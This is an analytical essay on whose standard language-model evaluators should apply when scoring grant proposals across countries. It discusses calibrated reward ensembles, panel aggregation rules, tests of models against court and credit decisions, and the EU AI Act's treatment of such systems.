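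Language models are a poor substitute for human jurors, although using several of them would be cheaper. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people who rated the same answers. On the quality of the answers, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two more subjective scales, the figures were 58% and 66%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that juries of different models did not help, possibly because the models make the same mistakes.

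### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to preserve disagreement without knowing who the annotators are. They use an ensemble, a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. For any two texts, some of the functions prefer the first. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of those functions equals the share of annotators who prefer the first text. Its error is the average of

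(weight preferring the first text − share of annotators preferring it)².

In the worked example, 76% of annotators prefer the claim-first summary. A single reward function that scores this summary higher has a weight of 1, so its error on this pair is (1 − 0.76)² = 0.058. The error is zero with two functions, where the one that scores the claim-first summary higher has a weight of 0.76 and the one that scores the context-first summary higher has a weight of 0.24.

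To build an ensemble, the developer collects several votes on each pair and keeps the percentages, not just the majority's choice. It trains one reward model on these percentages, trains a second on the remaining errors, adjusts the weights and repeats. Halpern and colleagues did this with up to eight models on each of four datasets. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single function that always picks a winner could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

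That is fairly easy to achieve, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also represent the split through the size of its reward gap. The ensemble adds separate rankings, each reflecting one consistent view across many texts.

The ranking with a weight of 0.24 may not be B's standard, though, because a third of the annotators who chose context-first come from A. Of all the annotators, 8% are people from A who chose it (0.8 × 0.1) and 16% are people from B who did (0.2 × 0.8). Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same percentages, so no method can recover the hidden groups from the percentages alone. If B's funder wants B's standard, it has to record who gave each rating.

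An ensemble that matches the annotators' split on every pair can still get their favourites wrong. Suppose half the annotators rank three versions of the summary claim-first, hybrid, context-first, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pair splits 50/50, and the hybrid is nobody's favourite. An ensemble whose rankings were spread evenly over all six possible orders would also split 50/50 on every pair, so it would be perfectly calibrated, but it would put the hybrid first a third of the time. This matters to a funder, which has to pick the best few proposals from a large pile.

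The funder also has to turn the split into a decision, because it cannot expect 24% of a grant to produce 24% of the research in the well proposal. If it follows the function with the most weight, it uses claim-first every time and the ensemble makes no difference. If it draws a function at random by weight for each decision, it uses context-first 24% of the time, but identical proposals can get different results. It could also show the split to a person, who would then need a rule for acting on it.

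### Four ways to decide

Suppose A and B set up a joint fund with 25 grants for 100 applicants, 80 from A and 20 from B. As before, 90% of A's proposals and 20% of B's open with the claim, so 76 proposals are claim-first and 24 are context-first. Quality has the same distribution in every group, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The reviewers' preferences for the two openings are also split 76 to 24, and each reviewer treats their preferred opening as worth 15 extra points, the same advantage that A's scorer gave the house style.

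The fund could decide in four ways:

- **Pooled majority.** All the reviewers compare all the proposals, and the majority's ranking decides.
- **Separate panels.** A panel with A's usual standard awards 20 grants to applicants from A, and a panel with B's usual standard awards five to applicants from B.
- **Applicant's choice.** Each applicant picks the rubric, and the scores go into one ranking.
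- **Every panel.** A claim-first panel and a context-first panel each approve their 25 favourites from the full list, and the fund pays only for proposals on both lists.

The table shows how many grants each group could expect.

| Rule | A, claim-first (72) | A, context-first (8) | B, context-first (16) | B, claim-first (4) | Grants awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | 23.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 25 |
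| Separate panels | 19.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 25 |
| Applicant's choice | 18.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25 |
| Every panel | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10.2 |

Under the pooled majority, nearly all the grants go to people who open with the claim. They need a quality of about 75 to get one, while everyone else needs about 90. B's 20 applicants share fewer than two grants, most of which go to the four who write the way people in A do.

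Separate panels give B its five grants whatever A's reviewers think, but applicants who write in their own country's less common style do worse. The eight applicants from A who open with the context do slightly worse than before, and the four from B who open with the claim lose almost everything they had. The fund could divide its panels by style instead of by country, but it would have to decide how much money each style should get and which other differences to ignore.

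If applicants choose the rubric, each group gets a quarter of what it applied for. This is the best result in the table, but it depends on the two rubrics being equally strict. If the context-first rubric were 5 points more generous, the number of context-first winners would rise from six to about nine, even if nobody changed how they wrote. Other applicants would soon notice, and they could use a chatbot to move a paragraph about their valley to page one in seconds to suit that rubric.

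The fund could set a separate pass mark for each rubric if it had ratings showing how far apart the rubrics were. It would also need to look for proposals that satisfy a rubric's wording but aren't good. *PReMISE* (2026) treats such cases as faults in the rubric and edits it until the judge gives high scores to texts that people would accept.

Requiring approval from every panel protects the majority here, not the minority. Only 24 proposals are written in the context-first panel's preferred style, so about ten of its 25 places go to very good claim-first proposals. The claim-first panel has 76 proposals in its own style to choose from and has room for fewer than one context-first proposal. Nearly 15 grants are not awarded. The rule would mainly reward applicants who write in a hybrid style that both panels accept, and over time it could push everyone towards that style.

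### Combining the panels' scores

The fund could instead combine the panels' scores. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this, in which the fund chooses a number α that sets how much it cares about the least satisfied panel. For scores j₁ to jₙ, the combined score is

w = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)),

with a geometric mean when α is 1. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score. Suppose the claim-first panel gives the well proposal 5 and the context-first panel gives it 8, while a duller proposal gets 6 from both. The well proposal wins on the average, 6.5 to 6. It still wins at α = 2, with 6.15, but at α = 3 it drops just below 6 and loses.

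*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model cannot adequately represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Its method therefore learns several reward models and trains a chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. A funder that scored proposals this way would favour those nobody objects to, which may not be the most original.

All these formulas assume that a 6 from one panel means the same as a 6 from the other. If the fund doubts this, it can use only the panels' rankings, but then there may be no majority winner. Suppose one panel ranks three proposals X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three panels prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so every proposal loses to another by two votes to one.

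The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when panels rank three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to a third, and give no single panel control over the result. A fund therefore has to choose which of these conditions to give up.

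### The right decisions for the wrong reasons

Suppose B's funder settles on a local rubric and finds that the evaluator agrees with B's panels on 85 of 100 past proposals. The evaluator may still not be using B's standard. If A's and B's standards lead to the same decision on those 85 proposals, an evaluator that ignored the rubric and applied A's standard would also score 85%. The two standards lead to different decisions only on the other 15, so the funder should report agreement on those separately.

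Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tried to measure whether models follow an organisation's way of deciding as well as its decisions. They describe each case by a list of features and use a regression to estimate how much weight the organisation gave each one. They do the same for the model's decisions, then compare the two sets of weights by cosine similarity:

similarity = (sum of organisation's weight × model's weight) / (length of organisation's weights × length of model's weights).

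The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if B's panels give field records a weight of 4 and local context a weight of 3, and a model gives them 4 and −3, the similarity is (16 − 9) / (5 × 5) = 0.28. The model rewards field records as much as the panels do but lowers scores for local context, which the panels reward.

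The first test used ten models and 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. It compared the weight each model gave to features of a case with the weight the court gave them. Similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and models with weights closer to the court's also predicted its decisions better (a correlation of 0.85). Telling the models which features the court had treated as important raised similarity by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stating a local standard explicitly can therefore bring a model much closer to it, at least where a court has spent decades explaining that standard in public.

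The second test, which used a German dataset of old consumer-credit decisions, shows that models with similar accuracy can approve very different shares of applicants. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants with 52.5% accuracy, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% with 48.3% accuracy. All five models tested were close to guessing, so the test does not show models reaching the right decisions with different weights from the bank's. Similarity to the bank's weights was also low for all five, between −0.25 and 0.06.

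After being given a description of the bank's policy, the models on average gave more weight to the applicant's checking account, which rose from 0.18 to 0.35 of the total weight. But four of the five models gave less weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, although the bank had used that too. Weller and Barkett could not tell whether the models were resisting a discriminatory practice or were unable to follow the policy in general. The failure may be welcome in this case, but models could also fail to apply a funder's convention that was unusual but fair.

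The method is also limited to the features that researchers have coded, and it assumes that each one adds or subtracts a fixed amount. That assumption would be a poor fit for a panel that values local context only when field records support it.

Asking the model which standard it used is not a reliable alternative. Claude labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of the credit cases, but gave it much less weight in its decisions than that suggests. An evaluator could likewise praise the well proposal's account of the valley in its comments and still mark the proposal down for it.

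## Who should set the standard

Somebody has to write a local rubric or choose the members of a simulated jury before an evaluator can use either. B's funder could leave that to the vendor in A, do it alone, or involve the people its grants affect.

### A common standard

People who favour a common standard want a score of 7 to mean the same thing in every country and institution. Applicants could then learn one set of conventions and use it with many funders, and newcomers who know no one on a panel could find out what panels reward. A common standard would also make it harder for local judges to favour people they know. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys on how common favouritism is. About nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was at least quite common.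 In the European Union, 68% agreed that bribery and connections were often the easiest way to get certain public services.

The surveys covered jobs and public services, not grant panels, and they record what people believe happens around them. A common standard can also favour some institutions, since most audits found that models scored the same paper slightly higher when it was attributed to a famous university.

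### A local standard

People who favour a local standard point out that a grant takes effect in a particular place. Reviewers in B may know which districts have groundwater and why the last project failed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the people most affected by a harm tend to understand it best. The choice of standard can also change nearly the whole ranking, as it did when Nunkoo and Thelwall had a model judge Mauritian research by its value to Mauritius.

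It is hard to decide who counts as local. A panel from B's capital may know little more about the valley than a panel in A, and the reviewers who know it best may be related to the applicants. One in five of B's annotators also preferred the summary that opened with the claim.

### A negotiated standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the affected parties to negotiate the standard. They point out that annotators who compare chatbot answers are usually judging whether an answer meets a criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than saying what they personally enjoy. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard, but somebody still has to justify that standard.

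Their proposal is contractualist, meaning a rule gets its authority from fair agreement among the people it affects. Its more demanding form requires the developer to be able to justify the rule to each of them on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Applicants in B could reasonably reject a 12-point bonus for A's house style, because it takes grants from equally good work and nobody needs it. A careless applicant might also want to reject the rule that evidence must support the claim, but villages that rely on the research would have a much stronger complaint if the funder dropped it.

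If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the rules the parties would have agreed to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes approximations for cases where full negotiation would take too much time and effort. But if a language model works out what the villagers would have accepted, its output again replaces their own decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little harm in each party running its own system where doing so hardly affects anyone else. That could work for two funders with separate budgets, but not for the joint fund of A and B, where every grant to one applicant leaves less for the others.

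They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single ranking of all outcomes. That is plausible, but a funder has to rank proposals. People could negotiate a rule that no proposal loses marks for opening with its context, and still not agree on which ten of forty acceptable proposals to fund.

### A trial report and a village project

The choice between these positions matters less for some documents. Suppose a clinical trial gives a new drug to 100 patients and the usual treatment to another 100. In the drug group, 30 people drop out and 49 of the remaining 70 recover. In the other group, nobody drops out and 55 recover. If the report ignores the dropouts, the drug looks better, with a recovery rate of 70% against 55%, but if none of the 30 recovered, its rate was only 49%.

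The omission would mislead a doctor in B just as badly as one in A, so both have reason to want the same rule about reporting dropouts. Many medical journals already use such rules, from a checklist for randomised trials called CONSORT. Other questions need local knowledge, such as whether clinics in B can keep the drug cold, and patients might want to negotiate which outcomes a trial measures. But neither gives anyone a good reason to hide the dropouts. An evaluator could apply this shared minimum standard without judging how the report orders its argument.

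Suppose the regional college asks for money to set up shared maintenance in ten villages. A common standard might count the pumps still working after five years and the cost per household. Those figures would be comparable across countries, and might expose a project set up mainly to pay a councillor's cousin. But one village may care most about whether its poorest families can draw water in a dry month, and another about whether it can run the scheme without the college, and a trial can't show which of these matters more.

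Local reviewers could weigh them, and might also know that two of the villages will never share a committee. But those reviewers might come from the families who already control the pumps. Negotiation seems to fit best here, because the villages, the college and the funder could agree on the outcomes before anyone scores the proposals. It would be slow with 300 proposals, though, and the most powerful people in each village might do most of the talking. A shared minimum standard is still possible, and could require a budget that adds up and a truthful account of whom the college consulted. That would remove some bad proposals but leave most of the ranking undecided.

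### A floor before preferences

Kazeev and Phan want developers to set a fixed minimum standard for AI in general before considering anyone's preferences. Under this standard, a system must aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not be less honest to get a better result, and if no answer respects all the limits, it should decline to answer. Kazeev and Phan distrust negotiation because people with harmful values could agree on a harmful standard, which would then look legitimate.

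Above the floor, they allow a lot of variation. They say a system should adapt its rhetorical style to local custom, and they treat direct and indirect communication as equally legitimate. By their scheme, A's house style is not part of the floor, so a scorer should not mark the well proposal down for opening with a description of a valley.

An obvious objection is that somebody still has to choose the floor. Kazeev and Phan address the charge that their floor is a set of Western, post-Enlightenment values. They grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but argue that each item can be checked against something other than popular opinion, such as the facts for accuracy and results for competence. This answer works well for the trial report, because whether 30 patients dropped out is a matter of fact. It helps little with the village project, because the floor does not determine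 which result counts. Kazeev and Phan accept that somebody must choose, and that where people dispute the goal, the choice is a legitimate tradeoff between values.

Kazeev and Phan also say that no new institution is needed, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. That would leave much of the choice with the organizations that already run them, such as OpenAI, which decided what counted as a fact in SimpleQA. But Kazeev and Phan also want each version of the floor to be published with reasons and open to challenge from affected communities, which brings back some of the negotiation they distrust.

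### When a model decides what "excellent" means

Even an agreed standard usually contains words that leave room for judgment, such as "excellent" and "rigorous". In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour distinguish ambiguous words from vague ones. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings. An excellent proposal, for example, could be an original one, a careful one or a useful one. A vague word has a clear meaning but an unclear boundary. A panel may agree that "rigorous" means that the evidence supports the claim, and still not know whether logbooks from one valley are enough. A definition in the prompt can remove the ambiguity, but the model still has to decide the borderline cases.

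Ambiguity collapse happens when a model picks one of several legitimate readings of a term and bypasses the debate through which people would normally choose. Two reviewers who disagree about the well proposal have to explain what they mean by "excellent", and one of them may change their mind, or they may decide that the rubric is wrong. If a model returns a 5 instead, that debate doesn't happen, and nobody learns that the proposal was a borderline case. If the funder later trains a new model on those scores, the first model's reading becomes the reference label. An open-ended word can also help a panel work together. An engineer and an anthropologist may both be happy to fund "excellent" work as long as they don't have to agree on a definition.

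Panels also have to settle on a reading, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions do this all the time. They think models are different because one model applies its reading to a vast number of cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure through which to challenge it. The last point can matter less in some institutions, since a panel of anonymous reviewers who publish no reasons is also hard to challenge. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much debate is lost.

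In an experiment by He and colleagues, several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its own models. They disagreed about what counts as a benefit to humanity in 85% of the scenarios. The researchers treated this as inconsistency and proposed tighter wording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement to a principle that reasonable people read differently. They argue that unanimous models could be worse, because users would not notice that a choice of interpretation had been made.

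One remedy they describe is to give a model several paraphrases of the same policy and send a case to people if the verdicts differ. B's funder could do this with its definition of "rigorous". This would catch proposals whose verdicts change with the wording, but if the model applied A's reading under every wording and marked down all context-first proposals, none of them would be sent for review. They also suggest asking whether a new case is more like an accepted example or a rejected one. This could suit B, whose panels may never have written their conventions down, if the examples come from B's own past decisions.

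### Who holds the decision in practice

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling an AI system aligned requires saying for whom, how closely and with what trade-offs. That makes alignment a problem of governance as well as engineering. Several parties each make part of the decision about the well proposal. The developer of the underlying language model chooses what it learns before it is used on grants. The vendor picks the past scores, and the funder sets the rubric, the pass mark and the human check. A regulator can demand tests or forbid a use, but applicants can do little except change how they write.

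The funder seems to have the final say because it can refuse to buy, but it may know very little about the product. LaCroix borrows three terms from the economics of delegation that describe this problem. Adverse selection means that the buyer cannot judge quality before signing, as when the vendor won't say whose ratings it used. Moral hazard means that the buyer cannot see what the vendor does afterwards, such as replacing the model without notice. Non-verifiability means that a fact may be known but impossible to prove to an outsider. For example, an applicant may be right that they lost marks because of the valley but be unable to prove it.

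A contract could deal with some of this by requiring the vendor to name its sources, announce every change and allow independent tests, but it would not resolve the conflict of interests. LaCroix points out that a system can be accurate and transparent and still serve one group at another's expense. The framework helps to locate that conflict but does not settle whose interests should prevail.

### What EU law covers

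The European Union's AI Act lists certain uses as high-risk and places duties on the organisations that supply and use such systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system is high-risk if it grades work that counts towards a final mark or assesses university applications, but not if it only gives students feedback. A hiring system is covered if its scores or shortlists appreciably influence the decision, even if a person makes the final choice, so an employer could not avoid the duties just by calling its evaluator advisory.

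The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A private employer could therefore buy a CV scorer in November 2027 and keep using it unchanged without these duties. If the owner retrains the scorer every year, its exemption will depend largely on whether new training data counts as a significant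 design change.

Article 10 of the Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. If B were in the EU, an exam grader trained only on A's students and then used in B might fail this requirement. But the article does not specify whose ratings should count as correct.

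The AI Act's high-risk list does not name research grants. The nearest entry, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance, including healthcare. A competitive grant to study wells does not fit that entry well. In a footnote on hiring, the European Commission says that a system for judging tenders or responses to requests for proposals is not high-risk unless it in effect selects or excludes the self-employed person behind the proposal.

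By the same reasoning, most project grants are probably not on the list, while a fellowship that chooses a person and pays a salary might be. La Caixa's scheme would be hard to classify, because a rejection at the AI-assisted stage also bars the researcher from leading a proposal in the next call. But the Commission's footnote is about contractors, so it may not apply to grants at all.

The 2026 regulation does help funders outside the list in one way. Organisations that use any AI system may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, though only in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this.

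### Disclosure and appeal

Outside the high-risk list, applicants depend largely on each institution's own rules, many of which restrict reviewers' use of AI or require reviewers to disclose it. Applicants cannot learn whose standard the model applied from a label on an AI review, even a clear one like AAAI's. For applicants to know this, B's funder would have to publish the rubric, the pass mark, the source of the ratings and how well the scores agree with those of local reviewers.

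Publishing all this would make the scorer easier to game. But applicants with coaches or well-connected colleagues would probably learn what scores well anyway, so secrecy mostly hurts applicants who have neither.

Some applicants also have a legal right to challenge a result. EU data protection law generally lets people contest a decision made by a machine alone, and have a person review it, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This rule may not cover a funder whose staff read every flagged proposal, as la Caixa's do, even if the staff nearly always agree with the model. For high-risk systems, the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

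How much an appeal can achieve depends on what went wrong. If the scorer missed the claim on page four, the applicant can point to the page and any competent reader can check. If the college's name lowered the mark, the applicant cannot show this from a single score, but the funder can run the proposal again without the name. If the scorer applied A's standard, a second reader who shares that standard will probably reject the proposal again, so the appeal would have to go to people who know how proposals in B work and have the power to change the rubric. If they upheld the appeal, the funder would need to rescore every proposal that opened with its context, because those proposals all lost marks under the same rule.
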